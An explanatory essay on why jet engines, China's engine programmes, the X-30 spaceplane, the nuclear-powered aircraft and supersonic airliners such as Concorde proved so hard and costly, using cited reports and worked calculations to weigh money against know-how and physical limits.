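Small losses in a jet engine's compressor matter so much because roughly half of the energy the engine extracts from the hot gas goes to driving it, according to Brian Potter, quoted in Isegoria's *Why it's so hard to build a jet engine* (2025). Suppose the gas yields 100 units of energy and a perfect compressor would need 40. A compressor that is 80% efficient takes 50 units and leaves 50 for other uses, while one that is 65% efficient takes 62 and leaves 38, almost a quarter less. Frank Whittle, the British engineer who built one of the first jet engines, succeeded partly because his compressor reached 80%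 efficiency when many people expected 65%.

Jet engines burn less fuel when the gas inside is hotter, so they are designed to run hot, which makes the turbine the hardest part to build. The fuel in a modern engine burns at 3,000°F (about 1,650°C) or more, above the melting point of the turbine blades. The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow passages inside them and over their surface. The turbine may also spin at more than 10,000 revolutions a minute, which pulls each blade outwards with great force. Whittle's first blades were stainless steel and failed often. Manufacturers later switched to nickel alloys, and many now cast each blade in the hottest parts of the turbine as a single crystal.

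Metal normally freezes into many small crystals, and the boundaries between them are weak points under heat and load. A foundry avoids these boundaries by pouring molten alloy into a ceramic mould and slowly lowering the mould out of the furnace, so the metal freezes from the bottom up. A narrow spiral at the base lets only one crystal grow into the blade. A ceramic core inside the mould forms the cooling passages, and workers dissolve the core afterwards. A second crystal, a shifted core or a speck of impurity can ruin the blade.

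Manufacturers rarely publish their yields, the share of castings good enough to use. Yields depend on doing every step well. If casting a blade takes 12 steps, 54% of blades are usable when each step goes right 95% of the time, and 89% are usable when each goes right 99% of the time. Much of the skill behind that difference is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the task and cannot fully learn from drawings and manuals.

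A rich company can make up for a low yield by casting more blades. Flaws that pass inspection are a more serious problem, since they may appear only after years of service. Even the most experienced companies miss some. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney, one of the three leading makers of large airliner engines, disclosed a manufacturing defect that required inspecting hundreds of engines. Liu (2026), in *China must solve its jet engine puzzle to challenge Airbus, Boeing*, expects those inspections to go on for years.

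Airlines want engines that run for tens of thousands of hours before an overhaul. Early jet engines fell far short of this. In 1951, engine failures in the US Air Force caused 149 major accidents, destroyed 95 aircraft and killed 25 pilots. Today a developer also has to show that an engine can cope with ice, heavy rain and birds, and that its casing will hold a blade that breaks off at full speed. The standard American endurance test lasts only 150 hours, but development takes years, mostly because engineers have to find out what fails, fix it and build up enough running hours to trust the result.

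Coordination is difficult too. Collins and Erickson estimate that the CFM56, a successful airliner engine from General Electric and the French company Snecma, may have needed as many as 2,000 engineers and 5,000 technicians. Seven thousand people form about 24 million pairs, so the companies had to divide the work. This is hard because even seemingly simple parts, such as the gearbox and starter, affect the rest of the design. A company that leaves them to a subcontractor can end up with faults throughout the engine.

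All this makes a new engine extremely expensive. Rolls-Royce spent $874 million, or close to $7 billion in 2025 dollars, on its RB211 engine around 1970. Delays and extra costs bankrupted the company, and the British government nationalised it. Potter cites an estimate that Pratt & Whitney spent about $10 billion, in 2016 dollars, on its geared turbofan, an engine whose gearbox lets the front fan turn more slowly than the turbine.

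Potter thinks the main difficulty with airliner engines is improving on those already on the market, rather than building one that works. An engine won't sell without such an improvement, so each project has to use temperatures, pressures or materials that engineers understand less well. Rolls-Royce tried carbon-fibre fan blades on the RB211 and had to give them up. Decades later, General Electric and its French partner made such blades work on their LEAP engine.

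### China's engine programmes

China started far behind the leading companies and has tried for half a century to catch up. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold it the rights and machinery to make the Spey, an engine for military aircraft. *Powering Proliferation*, a paper by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues for the American think tank CSIS, reports that observers expected production of the Chinese version to begin in about 10 years, but it took 30. The paper also dates the first homegrown engines from the production line to 2013, which would make it 37 years. Either way, Chinese engineers needed at least three times as long as expected to copy an existing engine, even with Rolls-Royce's permission and equipment.

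The next major engine, the WS-10, began with Russian technology. Russia needed money after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it gave China a licence to build the Su-27 fighter, along with whole assembly lines and engineers to advise in the factories. China exceeded the licence by copying the aircraft's technology for its own engine. Air Power Asia's *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (2026), an opinion piece, reports nearly 20,000 faults in the WS-10's first three years. Early turbine blades cracked because of impurities, and some engines stopped in flight. Its engineers improved the WS-10 by repeatedly testing and redesigning it.

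Dates for when the WS-10 became dependable vary. Air Power Asia says it was reliable enough for mass production by the early 2010s, but also that in 2017 the air force still limited it to aircraft with two engines, where a Russian engine could serve as a backup. The engine had improved by the end of the decade. Janes (2021) reports that from about September 2019, observers saw new J-20s, China's most advanced fighters in service, with a later version, the WS-10C, instead of Russian engines.

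Developers intended the WS-15 for the J-20 from the start. They began work in the late 1990s, and the engine first flew on a J-20 in 2022. Aviation Week's *China May Have Flown J-20 With Domestic WS-15 Engines* reported that the first J-20 with two WS-15s seems to have flown in June 2023. Three months before that flight, a manager at a Chinese materials institute had said the engine was already in serial production.

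Photographs did not support that claim until much later. Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* describes a picture the manufacturer released in January 2026, which shows a J-20A with WS-15 engines, still in the yellow primer of a newly built aircraft. In November 2026 VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* reported that the factory was fitting the engine on the production line, and gave its thrust as about 19 tonnes, against 14 or 15 for the WS-10C. So the engine reached production after a little under 30 years. Photographs of new aircraft show that China can build and fly the WS-15, but not how long the engine lasts.

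China is developing the CJ-1000A to replace the imported LEAP engines on its C919 airliner. Work began in 2007, and Aboulafia (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, recounts the delays. The developer planned to complete the first engine in 2016 but finished it in December 2017. It planned to have the engine in service by 2020, but instead redesigned it, because the first version relied heavily on Western suppliers and the Chinese government realised that foreign sanctions could stop it. Observers first saw the new, all-Chinese version in flight in March 2023. Aboulafia thought that even the revised target of 2030 was probably optimistic.

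The engine's developer has since finished most of the certification tests, and Chinese regulators may approve the engine in 2027 or 2028, according to HK01's *C919國產引擎據報適航取證收尾 長江-1000A油耗較進口降7%*, which relays a South China Morning Post report of November 2026. Engineers will then have to fit it to a C919 and test the two together. A new engine changes the loads on the airframe and the airflow over the wing, so regulators treat it as a major change to the aircraft. Liu reports an estimate that this stage could take up to two years, which would put airline service in 2030 at the earliest. The developer hopes the engine will burn 7% less fuel than the LEAP, but only regular airline service will show whether it does and how much maintenance it needs.

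By then the project will have lasted at least 23 years. Zhang Yanzhong, a leading figure in China's airliner programme, told television viewers in 2025 to be patient because engines take about 20 years to mature.

### Was knowledge the constraint?

Holderness and colleagues conclude that a lack of technical knowledge, more than a lack of resources, held China back. They note that Chinese agents obtained Western engine secrets, including some on turbine seals, but that Chinese companies had not become self-sufficient by using them. David Markov, a defence analyst they quote, says that many of China's engineers and production managers lack the skill that comes from apprenticeships and decades of specialised work. A stolen drawing shows a part's shape but may not include the casting conditions or the signs of a bad batch that an experienced foundry worker would recognise.

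Russia's engine companies had the opposite problem. They kept their knowledge after Soviet subsidies ended but lost production capacity. From 2009 to 2019 the country imported 80–90% of its machine tools. Russian engines also fell behind Western ones, so knowledge without money was not enough either.

The judgement that China had enough resources is doubtful for airliner engines. In 2011 the Chinese developer planned to spend an average of $300 million a year over five years. Rolls-Royce, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney had each spent between $1.4 billion and $2.0 billion on research and development in 2010 alone. Collins and Erickson warned at the time that China's budget might be too small for it to catch up. They also suspected that the government was providing more money off the books, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was. Some of the CJ-1000A's delay may therefore be due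 to lower spending.

Money arguably does buy tacit knowledge if the buyer keeps paying for long enough. People acquire it by making engines and seeing them fail, and China's air force paid for such failures for decades. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* estimates that J-20 production rose from about 20 aircraft a year in 2020 to about 120 a year in late 2025. Each J-20 has two engines, so the factory now needs around 240 engines a year for this aircraft alone. In 2011 China was importing 45 of the Russian engines that the WS-10 replaced.

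An air force can also use money to make up for missing skill. Holderness and colleagues estimate that Chinese engines last at most a quarter as long as Western ones. An air force can buy four such engines where a Western air force would need one, and each gives engineers more experience. An airline would lose money with such an engine, because fuel and maintenance matter more to airlines than the purchase price. This may be one reason China's fighter engines entered service well before its airliner engine.

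The quality of Chinese engines still seems to lag behind the quantity. Steve Russell, who runs advanced projects at General Electric's engine business, told reporters that American engines were about ten times as reliable as Chinese ones, needing deep overhauls after thousands of flight hours instead of hundreds, but that Chinese engines were improving, according to 19FortyFive. Russell was arguing for investment in a new generation of American engines, so he had a reason to stress both the lead and the threat to it. Wong wrote in *China Still Borrows From the West For Highest Tech* (2026) that China still struggled to mass-produce large, high-quality turbine blades.

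Export controls make it harder to tell what caused the delays. Western governments restricted arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. All three leading engine companies refused to share any important design or production technology for airliner engines. The threat of sanctions made the CJ-1000A's developer start again with Chinese parts, a delay of years that a company in a friendly country would have avoided. Controls can also make a government more determined to spend. The United States stopped engine exports to China for several weeks in 2025, and the maker of the C919 delivered 15 aircraft that year after planning 75. Liu argues that this vindicated China's effort to build its own engine.

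Controls probably do not explain everything, though. China could still buy advanced machine tools from Germany, Japan and Italy. France has faced no such embargo and builds its own fighter engines, yet Aboulafia notes that it has never built an airliner engine alone. It makes them in partnership with General Electric, perhaps because that was cheaper.

The Spey is the best evidence that know-how itself takes time to acquire, because Rolls-Royce was willing to sell the technology and kept exporting parts for the engine even after 1989. But it is also an imperfect test, because China was poor in the 1980s, and a government with more money to spend on the Spey might have had it in production sooner.

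## Physical limits: rockets, spaceplanes and the nuclear aircraft

Chinese engine makers knew their goal was possible because companies elsewhere had already reached it. The engineers who worked on a spaceplane and a nuclear-powered aircraft had no such assurance. Physics made both projects hard, but most of the limits the engineers met applied only to a particular design. The projects are therefore weaker evidence that money cannot overcome physical limits than people sometimes claim. Rockets best illustrate the difference between a limit set by physics and a limit of one design, because a short equation describes a rocket's main physical limit.

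### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backwards. Suppose a rocket of mass m ejects a small mass of exhaust, dm, at speed v_e. The rocket gains as much forward momentum as the exhaust carries backwards, so its speed rises by:

dv = v_e · dm / m

The gain depends on how large the puff of exhaust is compared with the whole rocket. Early in the flight, each kilogram of exhaust achieves little because the rocket is still heavy with propellant. Adding up all the small gains, from the lift-off mass m₀ to the final mass m₁, gives the rocket equation:

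Δv = v_e · ln(m₀/m₁), or m₁/m₀ = e^(−Δv/v_e)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed. Engineers usually quote an engine's specific impulse, in seconds, instead of its exhaust speed. The exhaust speed is the specific impulse times 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface. Good engines that burn hydrogen with oxygen reach a specific impulse of about 450 seconds in a vacuum, or an exhaust speed of about 4.41 km/s.

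A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s. A rocket also has to overcome gravity and air resistance, so designers allow for about 9.3 km/s in total. With an exhaust speed of 4.41 km/s, the rocket loses half its remaining mass for every 3.06 km/s it gains. Reaching orbit takes slightly more than three halvings, which leaves 12.2% of the lift-off mass.

That 12.2% has to include the tanks, engines and everything else that is not propellant. A 500-tonne rocket arrives in orbit weighing 61 tonnes. If its structure and engines make up 10% of the lift-off mass, or 50 tonnes, it can carry 11 tonnes of payload. If they make up 12%, or 60 tonnes, less than one tonne is left. If the structure and engines turn out 20% heavier than planned, the rocket loses more than nine-tenths of its payload.

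A better engine helps only a little. Raising the specific impulse by 1% adds 1.3 tonnes to the mass that reaches orbit, but a 2.6% increase in the mass of the structure cancels the gain. Engines also have little room left to improve. Burning hydrogen with oxygen releases about 13.4 million joules per kilogram of propellant. An engine that turned all of this energy into motion would have an exhaust speed of 5.18 km/s, or a specific impulse of 528 seconds. Existing engines reach 85% of that speed, and even the perfect engine would bring only 17% of the lift-off mass to orbit.

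### Going round a limit

Rockets reach orbit with useful payloads because they drop their empty tanks and engines on the way. Suppose a 500-tonne rocket has two stages, and each supplies half the speed. Each burn leaves 35% of the mass the rocket had when that burn began. The spent stage's structure makes up 12 percentage points of that, so dropping it leaves 23%. After two stages, the payload is 23% of 23%, or about 5% of the lift-off mass. That is 26 tonnes, compared with less than one for the single-stage rocket with equally heavy structure.

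Both stages still obey the rocket equation, so with these engines no number of stages could deliver more than 12.2% of the lift-off mass, even if the structure weighed nothing. Staging also requires extra engines and a separation that works every time, and the rocket's owner loses the dropped stages unless they can be landed, as they are with reusable rockets.

The limits on a rocket differ in how widely they apply:

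| Limit | Applies to | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| More speed needs faster exhaust or a larger share of propellant | Every rocket | None known |
| Specific impulse of at most about 528 seconds | Engines burning hydrogen with oxygen | Another source of energy |
| Structure and engines at 10–12% of lift-off mass | Particular materials and shapes | Lighter materials or a better shape |
| Almost no payload | A single-stage rocket with heavy structure | Staging |

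The first limit is the conservation of momentum, a law of nature that no amount of money can change. The second also follows from a law of nature, but it applies to only one pair of propellants. Designers of nuclear rockets, which heat hydrogen in a reactor, have aimed for a specific impulse of around 850 seconds. That would let a third of the lift-off mass reach orbit, though a heavy reactor would take up part of it. The last two are design limits. More money may not help much if engineers keep the same design, but it can pay for a search for a different one.

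### The X-30 spaceplane

A hydrogen rocket typically carries about six times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. An aircraft that took oxygen from the air could avoid carrying much of that oxygen. The National Aero-Space Plane programme, which the US Department of Defense and NASA formally began in December 1985, aimed to use this idea to reach orbit without dropping any stages. Its experimental aircraft, the X-30, was meant to take off from a runway with a crew of two, accelerate to 25 times the speed of sound (Mach 25), enter orbit and land on a runway.

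The plan depended on a scramjet, short for supersonic combustion ramjet. An ordinary ramjet has no compressor. Its forward speed rams air into the engine, which slows the air to below the speed of sound before burning fuel in it. Above about Mach 6, slowing the air heats it so much that burning the fuel adds little useful thrust. A scramjet keeps the air supersonic throughout, so the hydrogen fuel has only about a thousandth of a second to mix and burn.

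A scramjet cannot start from rest. According to GAO's *National Aerospace Plane* (1992), the X-30 would use a low-speed system up to Mach 3, a ramjet to Mach 6 and a scramjet to Mach 16, with rockets supplying more and more of the thrust after that. The front of the aircraft's underside would serve as the engine's air intake and the rear as its exhaust nozzle, so changing either the aircraft's shape or the engine meant changing the other.

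GAO listed five critical technologies for the X-30: the engine, light heat-resistant materials, the integration of engine and airframe, computer simulation of the airflow, and hydrogen as both fuel and coolant. The plane needed all five at once, unlike a project in Scherer's model of parallel approaches, where one success is enough. If each technology had an independent 80% chance of meeting its target, the chance that all five did would be 0.8^5, or about 33%.

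Money could improve those odds by paying for backups. With two independent approaches to each technology, the chance that at least one would work is 96%, and the chance that all five technologies would succeed rises to 82%. But each backup would have to fit the rest of the aircraft. GAO's *National Aero-Space Plane* (1988) warned that the design of one component could greatly affect the performance of another, and that one late technology could delay the whole programme.

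Testing was also difficult because American ground facilities could not reproduce the full conditions inside a scramjet for sustained periods above Mach 8. Engineers would have to fly the engine to learn how it behaved over half of its speed range, and the United States had never flown a scramjet.

### What fell behind, and what money had to do with it

By 1992 some of the work was going well. Small scramjets had reached 80–95% of their expected efficiency at Mach 8, and 73 of 75 batches of slush hydrogen, a dense mixture of frozen and liquid hydrogen, had met the target consistency in 1991 tests. The engine's lower-speed parts did worse. The low-speed system produced 16% less thrust than it needed between rest and Mach 1.7, and the first ramjet design could not take in enough fuel to accelerate the aircraft past Mach 3. In a report, the contractors blamed the ramjet problem on poor communication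 between the companies, which had worked out their airflow and fuel requirements separately before they began working together.

Engine materials were also behind schedule. The contractors doubted whether one of their main choices, a compound of molybdenum and rhenium, would survive in the engine. They had tested most engine materials only in samples no larger than one inch by four inches.

Weight was the most serious problem. The programme had set a maximum take-off weight of 193 tonnes (425,000 pounds). In November 1991 the contractors kept to their own, lower target by fixing the aircraft's size and reducing the fuel it carried, which left too little to reach orbit. Officials estimated that an X-30 with enough fuel would weigh at least 250 tonnes. The contractors then proposed a new shape and other changes, but the projected weight still ranged from 145 to 222 tonnes.

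The projected cost rose from $3.1 billion in 1986 to as much as $17 billion in 1992, more than quadrupling after adjusting for inflation. Much of the increase came from a poor first estimate. Officials told GAO that the $3.1 billion was for an aircraft of about 23 tonnes, a seventh of the later weight goal, and that no detailed analysis supported it. By the 1993 budget, the two agencies had received only about $1.7 billion for the main phase of development, besides contributions from industry and NASA's own staff and facilities.

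Programme officials told GAO for its 1988 audit that extra funding might reduce the technical risk and the delays, but might not make the technology mature any faster. Both could be true, because a larger budget could pay for spare parts and alternative designs, so that one failure would not hold up the schedule, but engineers would still have to wait for one test before designing the next. This was a prediction by the people running the programme, and GAO did not test it.

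Nobody else tested it either, because the budget was cut instead. The programme received $355 million for 1992 and 1993 together, instead of the expected $607 million, and officials blamed the shortfall for many of the postponed tests. The contractors also gave up some of the more advanced materials because they could not develop them in time to start building the aircraft in April 1993, as planned. This was a large sacrifice because the aircraft was already too heavy.

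GAO's *National Aero-Space Plane* (1993) reported that unstable funding and a lack of direction from the top had held the programme back, and that the decision to build the X-30 had been put off. The programme ended without building it. This record is good evidence that the original price and schedule were unrealistic, but it doesn't show whether $17 billion would have bought a working spaceplane.

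In 2004 NASA's X-43A, a small uncrewed aircraft, flew on scramjet power at almost Mach 10 for about ten seconds after a rocket had brought it up to speed. The flight showed that scramjets can work at such speeds, but it did not test the X-30's combination of low weight, heat resistance and several engine modes.

For its next large attempt at a single-stage vehicle, NASA gave up the scramjet and used rockets. The X-33, which Lockheed Martin began developing in 1996, was a smaller test version of the planned spaceplane and was not meant to reach orbit. To save weight, its hydrogen tanks were made of composite material in a complicated shape with several lobes. In a ground test in November 1999, hydrogen seeped through tiny cracks in the inner skin of one tank. As the tank warmed, the trapped gas expanded and tore the outer layers away. NASA ended the project in 2001, after the agency and Lockheed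 Martin had spent about $1.3 billion.

The X-33's tank failed even though the X-30's engineers had successfully tested a smaller, less complicated model composite tank with liquid hydrogen in 1991. In 2014 NASA and Boeing successfully tested a composite hydrogen tank 5.5 metres across, with a simpler shape than the X-33's, so the failure was specific to the X-33's design. With more money, Lockheed Martin could have replaced the tank, but a new tank alone would not have made the full-size spaceplane light enough to reach orbit.

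### Why a nuclear aircraft is heavy

Work on the nuclear aircraft, which was attractive for its range, began in 1946. A kilogram of uranium-235 can release nearly two million times as much energy as a kilogram of jet fuel, so a nuclear-powered bomber could in principle stay in the air for days. But engineers had to transfer that energy to the air flowing through the engine without making the aircraft too heavy or harming its crew.

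In an ordinary jet engine, the flame heats the air, and designers can keep the surrounding metal cooler than the gas. In a reactor, solid fuel heats the air. Because heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones, the fuel has to stay hotter than the air leaving the reactor throughout nuclear-powered flight. Small temperature differences mattered a great deal. GAO describes two versions of the engine that General Electric planned. One would heat the air entering the turbine to about 815°C and produce 26,000 pounds of thrust. The other, with better fuel elements, would reach about 925°C and produce 42,000 pounds, or 62% more.

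The weight of the shield favoured a smaller reactor, but a smaller reactor has to give up the same heat from less material. A spherical reactor 1.5 metres across, inside a shield one metre thick with an average density of three tonnes per cubic metre, would need 62 tonnes of shielding. Shrinking the reactor to one metre across would cut the shield to 41 tonnes, but each litre of the reactor would then have to produce 3.4 times as much power. The fuel may melt or corrode unless engineers find a better way to remove the heat or a material that can withstand it.

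In 1949 engineers divided the radiation shield, putting part of it around the reactor and part around the crew compartment. According to the *Chronological History of NEPA and GE-ANP*, an account of the project and General Electric's part in it, this cut the aircraft's total weight by 30%. The aircraft would still have weighed about 295 tonnes, well over one and a half times as much as the B-36, the largest American bomber of the time. The divided shield also let more radiation reach the rest of the aircraft, so engineers had to find out how it would affect tyres, oils and electronics.

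The programme paid for two ways to remove heat from the reactor. In General Electric's direct cycle, air from the compressor flowed straight through the reactor and out through the turbine. The design was simple, but air removes heat poorly, so the reactor needed a large surface and a large shield. In Pratt & Whitney's indirect cycle, liquid metal carried the heat to the jet engine through a second loop of pipes. Liquid metal removes heat much better than air, so the reactor could be smaller and the shield lighter. But in 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission noted that nobody had yet used the planned coolant in a reactor, that the structural alloy was still under development, and that Pratt & Whitney had never built or run a reactor.

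### Half the money and no steady plan

In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whether nuclear-powered flight could work. The resulting Lexington Report concluded that some version of it was very likely achievable, though not guaranteed, given enough money and skilled people. The *Chronological History* gives the report's estimate as 15–20 years and $2 billion.

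The programme ended twelve and a half years later, after spending about half that sum. President Kennedy said that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Ignoring inflation, that would have brought the total to at least the Lexington figure. The failure to fly by 1961 therefore does not contradict the 1948 estimate, although the estimate may have been too optimistic about how useful the aircraft would be.

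The money also did not support one steady plan. GAO counted eight periods with different aims in nine years:

| Period | Main aim |
|---|---|
| April 1952 – May 1953 | Demonstrate nuclear flight |
| May 1953 – November 1954 | Applied research and components |
| November 1954 – December 1956 | Bomber with a supersonic dash |
| January – March 1957 | Experimental development, with no plan to fly |
| April 1957 – February 1958 | Experimental development, with a plan to fly |
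| March – October 1958 | Militarily useful aircraft |
| October 1958 – July 1959 | Low-level bomber and missile launcher |
| July 1959 – March 1961 | High-performance reactors |

In its 1963 report on the programme, GAO concluded that such complex work could not reach its goal efficiently without more stable aims. But it did not examine whether the changes in aims were justified, and it thought nobody could measure their effect precisely.

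### Physics or direction?

Some of the changes followed from technical problems. In 1954–56, the Air Force wanted a bomber that would cruise on nuclear power and then burn extra chemical fuel for a supersonic dash to its target. When engineers began designing the reactors in detail, they found that the available materials could not deliver the required performance, so the aircraft would be heavier than planned and its dash shorter. Two military review boards agreed in 1957 that nobody could build it with existing technology. The Air Force later told GAO that the goal had changed because estimates of what engineers could achieve and what the military needed kept changing.

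Herbert York, the Defense Department's head of research, argued in July 1959 that the programme had looked for short cuts to an early flight and relied on "brute force and expensive approaches". Most of the $900 million spent so far had gone on turbine machinery, buildings, radiation tests and materials that could fly soonest, and very little on the high-performance reactor that the aircraft most needed. Even with these short cuts, he expected an aircraft that could "just barely fly" to take at least four more years.

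General Electric and other supporters of the programme blamed its sponsors. They thought the engineers had made good progress, but the government would neither commit to a military use for the aircraft nor set a date for flying it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the work for Congress, complained in 1959 that seven advisory committees had reviewed it in a decade and that contractors still did not know the programme's direction. The committee also expected budget cuts to delay nuclear flight by at least a year. General Electric, the Air Force's chief of staff and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission all favoured an early flight. They argued that aviation had always advanced step by step and that prototypes always perform modestly.

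The engineering record gives this view some support. In January 1956 General Electric ran a turbojet on reactor heat alone, and in the last tests, which ended in early 1961, it also started two engines that way. It also found better materials for the moderator, which slows neutrons in the reactor. In September 1957 it found that one could work in air at about 650°C, and by April 1958 it had another that was stable at about 870°C. But water vapour corroded an early type of ceramic fuel until engineers found a coating for it, and a power surge in late 1958 melted part of a test reactor and caused a six-month delay.

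General Electric, the largest contractor, had an interest in blaming its customer, and York had to weigh the aircraft against other weapons. Their dispute was over whether a slow, heavy aircraft was worth building as a first step, or would only take money and people from the reactor that a useful bomber needed. They disagreed less about physics than it seems. In May 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers concluded that a direct-cycle engine could fly an experimental aircraft, and York's estimate implied much the same.

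A longer and steadier programme would at least have settled which engine was better. In early 1960 an advisory group preferred the indirect cycle but recommended keeping both engines until reactor tests due in 1962. This followed Scherer's logic of parallel approaches, with a date for dropping the weaker one. In January 1961 the outgoing administration proposed halving the budget and keeping only one engine, without saying which. Kennedy cancelled both in March, before the tests could take place.

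The nuclear aircraft is therefore weak evidence that more money would have failed. It is better evidence that spending on hangars and turbines does little when the reactor is the bottleneck. Safety concerns might have stopped the program anyway. A 1957 review advised against test flights over the continental United States with a reactor that could release much radioactive material in a crash, and the Atomic Energy Commission later refused to let the Air Force fly from the commission's Idaho site.

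The aircraft was also losing its purpose. The Air Force had started work on ballistic missiles at about the same time, and ordinary bombers had improved too. In 1959 the Deputy Secretary of Defense cited a study that found nuclear aircraft offered no substantial advantage over chemically fuelled ones. A nuclear bomber had to be better than the missiles and bombers the Air Force could already buy, just as supersonic airliners later had to compete with slower, cheaper ones. By contrast, the Moon landing, which Kennedy announced as a goal two months after cancelling the programme, would count as a success however heavy or slow the spacecraft was.

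## Why airliners stopped getting faster

Unlike the nuclear aircraft, which never flew, the supersonic Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But airlines preferred slower aircraft, and today's airliners cruise no faster than those of the late 1950s.

### The view from 1965

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, traced the record in a 2014 talk on the future of computing, published as Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014).

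| Decade | Airliner | Speed, km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | Junkers G 24 | 170 |
| 1930s | Douglas DC-3 | 333 |
| 1940s | Boeing Stratocruiser | 480 |
| 1950s | Boeing 707 | nearly 1,000 |
| 2010s | Boeing 787 | about 900 |

Airliner speeds rose almost sixfold between the mid-1920s and the late 1950s, doubling about every 13 years. At that rate, airliners would have reached more than 35,000 km/h by 2025, faster than a satellite in low orbit. The trend had to break at some point, but an engineer in 1965 had good reasons to expect at least one more doubling. Fighters had been flying faster than sound for over a decade, and that year an experimental American bomber, the XB-70, reached Mach 3. Britain and France, the Soviet Union, and the United States were all funding supersonic airliners. Boeing put its best engineers on its supersonic airliner, the 2707, and saw the 747 as a stopgap that would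 end up carrying freight.

As of 1963, no aircraft had spent more than an hour at Mach 2, but a supersonic airliner would have to do so several times a day and last for 30,000 flight hours. Douglas, a rival manufacturer, had warned the US Air Force that such a plane would need "virtually unlimited resources" and might still lose money.

### What speed costs

Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it exceeds the speed of sound while the aircraft is still flying at around Mach 0.8, or 80% of that speed. Shock waves then form and turn useful energy into heat, which adds drag. Airliners cruise at about Mach 0.85, just below the speed at which this drag rises steeply. A powerful engine can push an aircraft past Mach 1, but the shock waves remain as long as it flies that fast.

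The effect on fuel follows from an equation much like the one for rockets. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. An aircraft that gets L units of lift for every D units of drag therefore needs thrust equal to its weight divided by L/D. Let c be the kilograms of fuel its engines burn in an hour for each kilogram of thrust, and V its speed. Over a distance R, its weight falls from W₀ to W₁:

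W₁/W₀ = e^(−R/K), where K = V · (L/D) / c

A plane with a larger K burns less fuel on the same trip. At cruising speed, Concorde had an L/D of about 7 and a c of about 1.2, while an early 747 had an L/D of about 17 and a c of about 0.63. Concorde cruised at 2,150 km/h and the 747 at 900 km/h, so K was about 12,500 km for Concorde and 24,300 km for the 747.

Concorde's engines burned almost twice as much fuel per hour for each unit of thrust as a subsonic airliner's, but the aircraft flew 2.4 times as far in that hour, so they used less fuel per mile for the same thrust. Concorde's low lift-to-drag ratio more than cancelled this advantage, because the aircraft needed more thrust to carry the same weight.

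On the 5,550 km from London to New York, cruising flight would burn fuel equal to 36% of Concorde's take-off weight and 20% of the 747's. Passengers and cargo made up about 6% of Concorde's take-off weight and 20% of the 747's. Concorde would therefore burn about 6 kg of fuel for each kilogram it delivered, and the 747 about 1 kg. These figures leave out the fuel for take-off, climb and reserves, which put Concorde at a further disadvantage because its thin, swept-back wings worked poorly at low speed.

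Longer routes were not feasible. A 9,000 km Pacific crossing would have burned fuel equal to 51% of the take-off weight in cruise alone, and full tanks held only about 52%, leaving almost nothing for the rest of the flight.

### Concorde against the 747

| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | about 2,150 km/h | about 900 km/h |
| London to New York | 3.5 hours | 7–8 hours |
| Seats | about 100 | about 400 |
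| Payload as a share of weight | 6% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 14 in airline service | more than 1,500 built |

Concorde also cost about twice as much to buy, or eight times as much per seat. A faster aircraft can make up for some of this by flying more trips a day, but British Airways used its Concordes for an average of only 2.6 hours a day, not the 7.5 it had planned.

Round-trip Concorde tickets could cost $12,000 to $14,000, according to SlashGear's *Why The Original Concorde Supersonic Jet Failed*. If a comfortable seat on a slower aircraft cost $5,000, a Concorde passenger was paying roughly $1,000 extra for each hour saved. Few people value their time that highly, and further increases in speed save less and less time. Doubling the speed of a seven-hour flight saves 3.5 hours, doubling it again saves only 1.75, and neither shortens the time spent getting to and through airports.

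### Why the 2707 died and Concorde hardly sold

President Kennedy announced the American programme in June 1963, the day after Pan Am reserved six Concordes. Boeing's winning design had wings that swung outwards for landing and back for supersonic flight. As engineers worked out the details, the aircraft became too heavy to cross the Atlantic. Extra fuel or larger engines added more weight, and in 1968 Boeing switched to a fixed wing.

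The sonic boom was harder to design away. In 1964 the Air Force flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months to test residents' reactions. Eight booms a day broke 147 windows in downtown skyscrapers and led to thousands of damage claims, according to Daily Kos' *Concorde The Supersonic Flop* (2018). Most residents thought they could accept such booms permanently, but about 27% said they could not, and an airline network would have needed the consent of many cities. By the late 1960s, planners expected supersonic flights to be confined to the oceans, which ruled out many of the best routes.

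In late 1969 the government also told Boeing to make the 2707 12 decibels quieter, which required heavier engines and a larger wing. Boeing now expected the aircraft to weigh about 45 tonnes more than a 747, carry two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much. It told the government it no longer planned to produce the aircraft. The programme had spent over $800 million and produced a wooden mock-up when Congress ended its funding in 1971. Arena Magazine's *The Dream of Speed* recounts that 216 representatives and 51 senators voted against the funding.

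Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, blames the government. In *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the company argues that officials specified a 300-seat, Mach 3 aircraft for glory, and that the United States later banned supersonic flight over land to protect its own manufacturers from Concorde. The first point has some force, since 300 expensive seats would have been hard to fill. The second is less convincing, because complaints about sonic booms from military aircraft began in the 1950s. The ban also came in 1973, two years after Congress ended the Boeing 2707 program, although the prospect of a ban had already hurt the plane's economics.

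Concorde survived because Britain and France had signed a treaty that neither could leave. Its development cost taxpayers around £1.5 billion, according to SBS's *What ever happened to the promise of supersonic flight?*, about nine times the estimate when the treaty was signed. Airlines once held options on more than 100 aircraft. Then the oil price roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which hurt Concorde most because it burned so much fuel per passenger. Almost every airline cancelled its options. Only Air France and British Airways, both owned by the governments that had paid for Concorde, put it into service.

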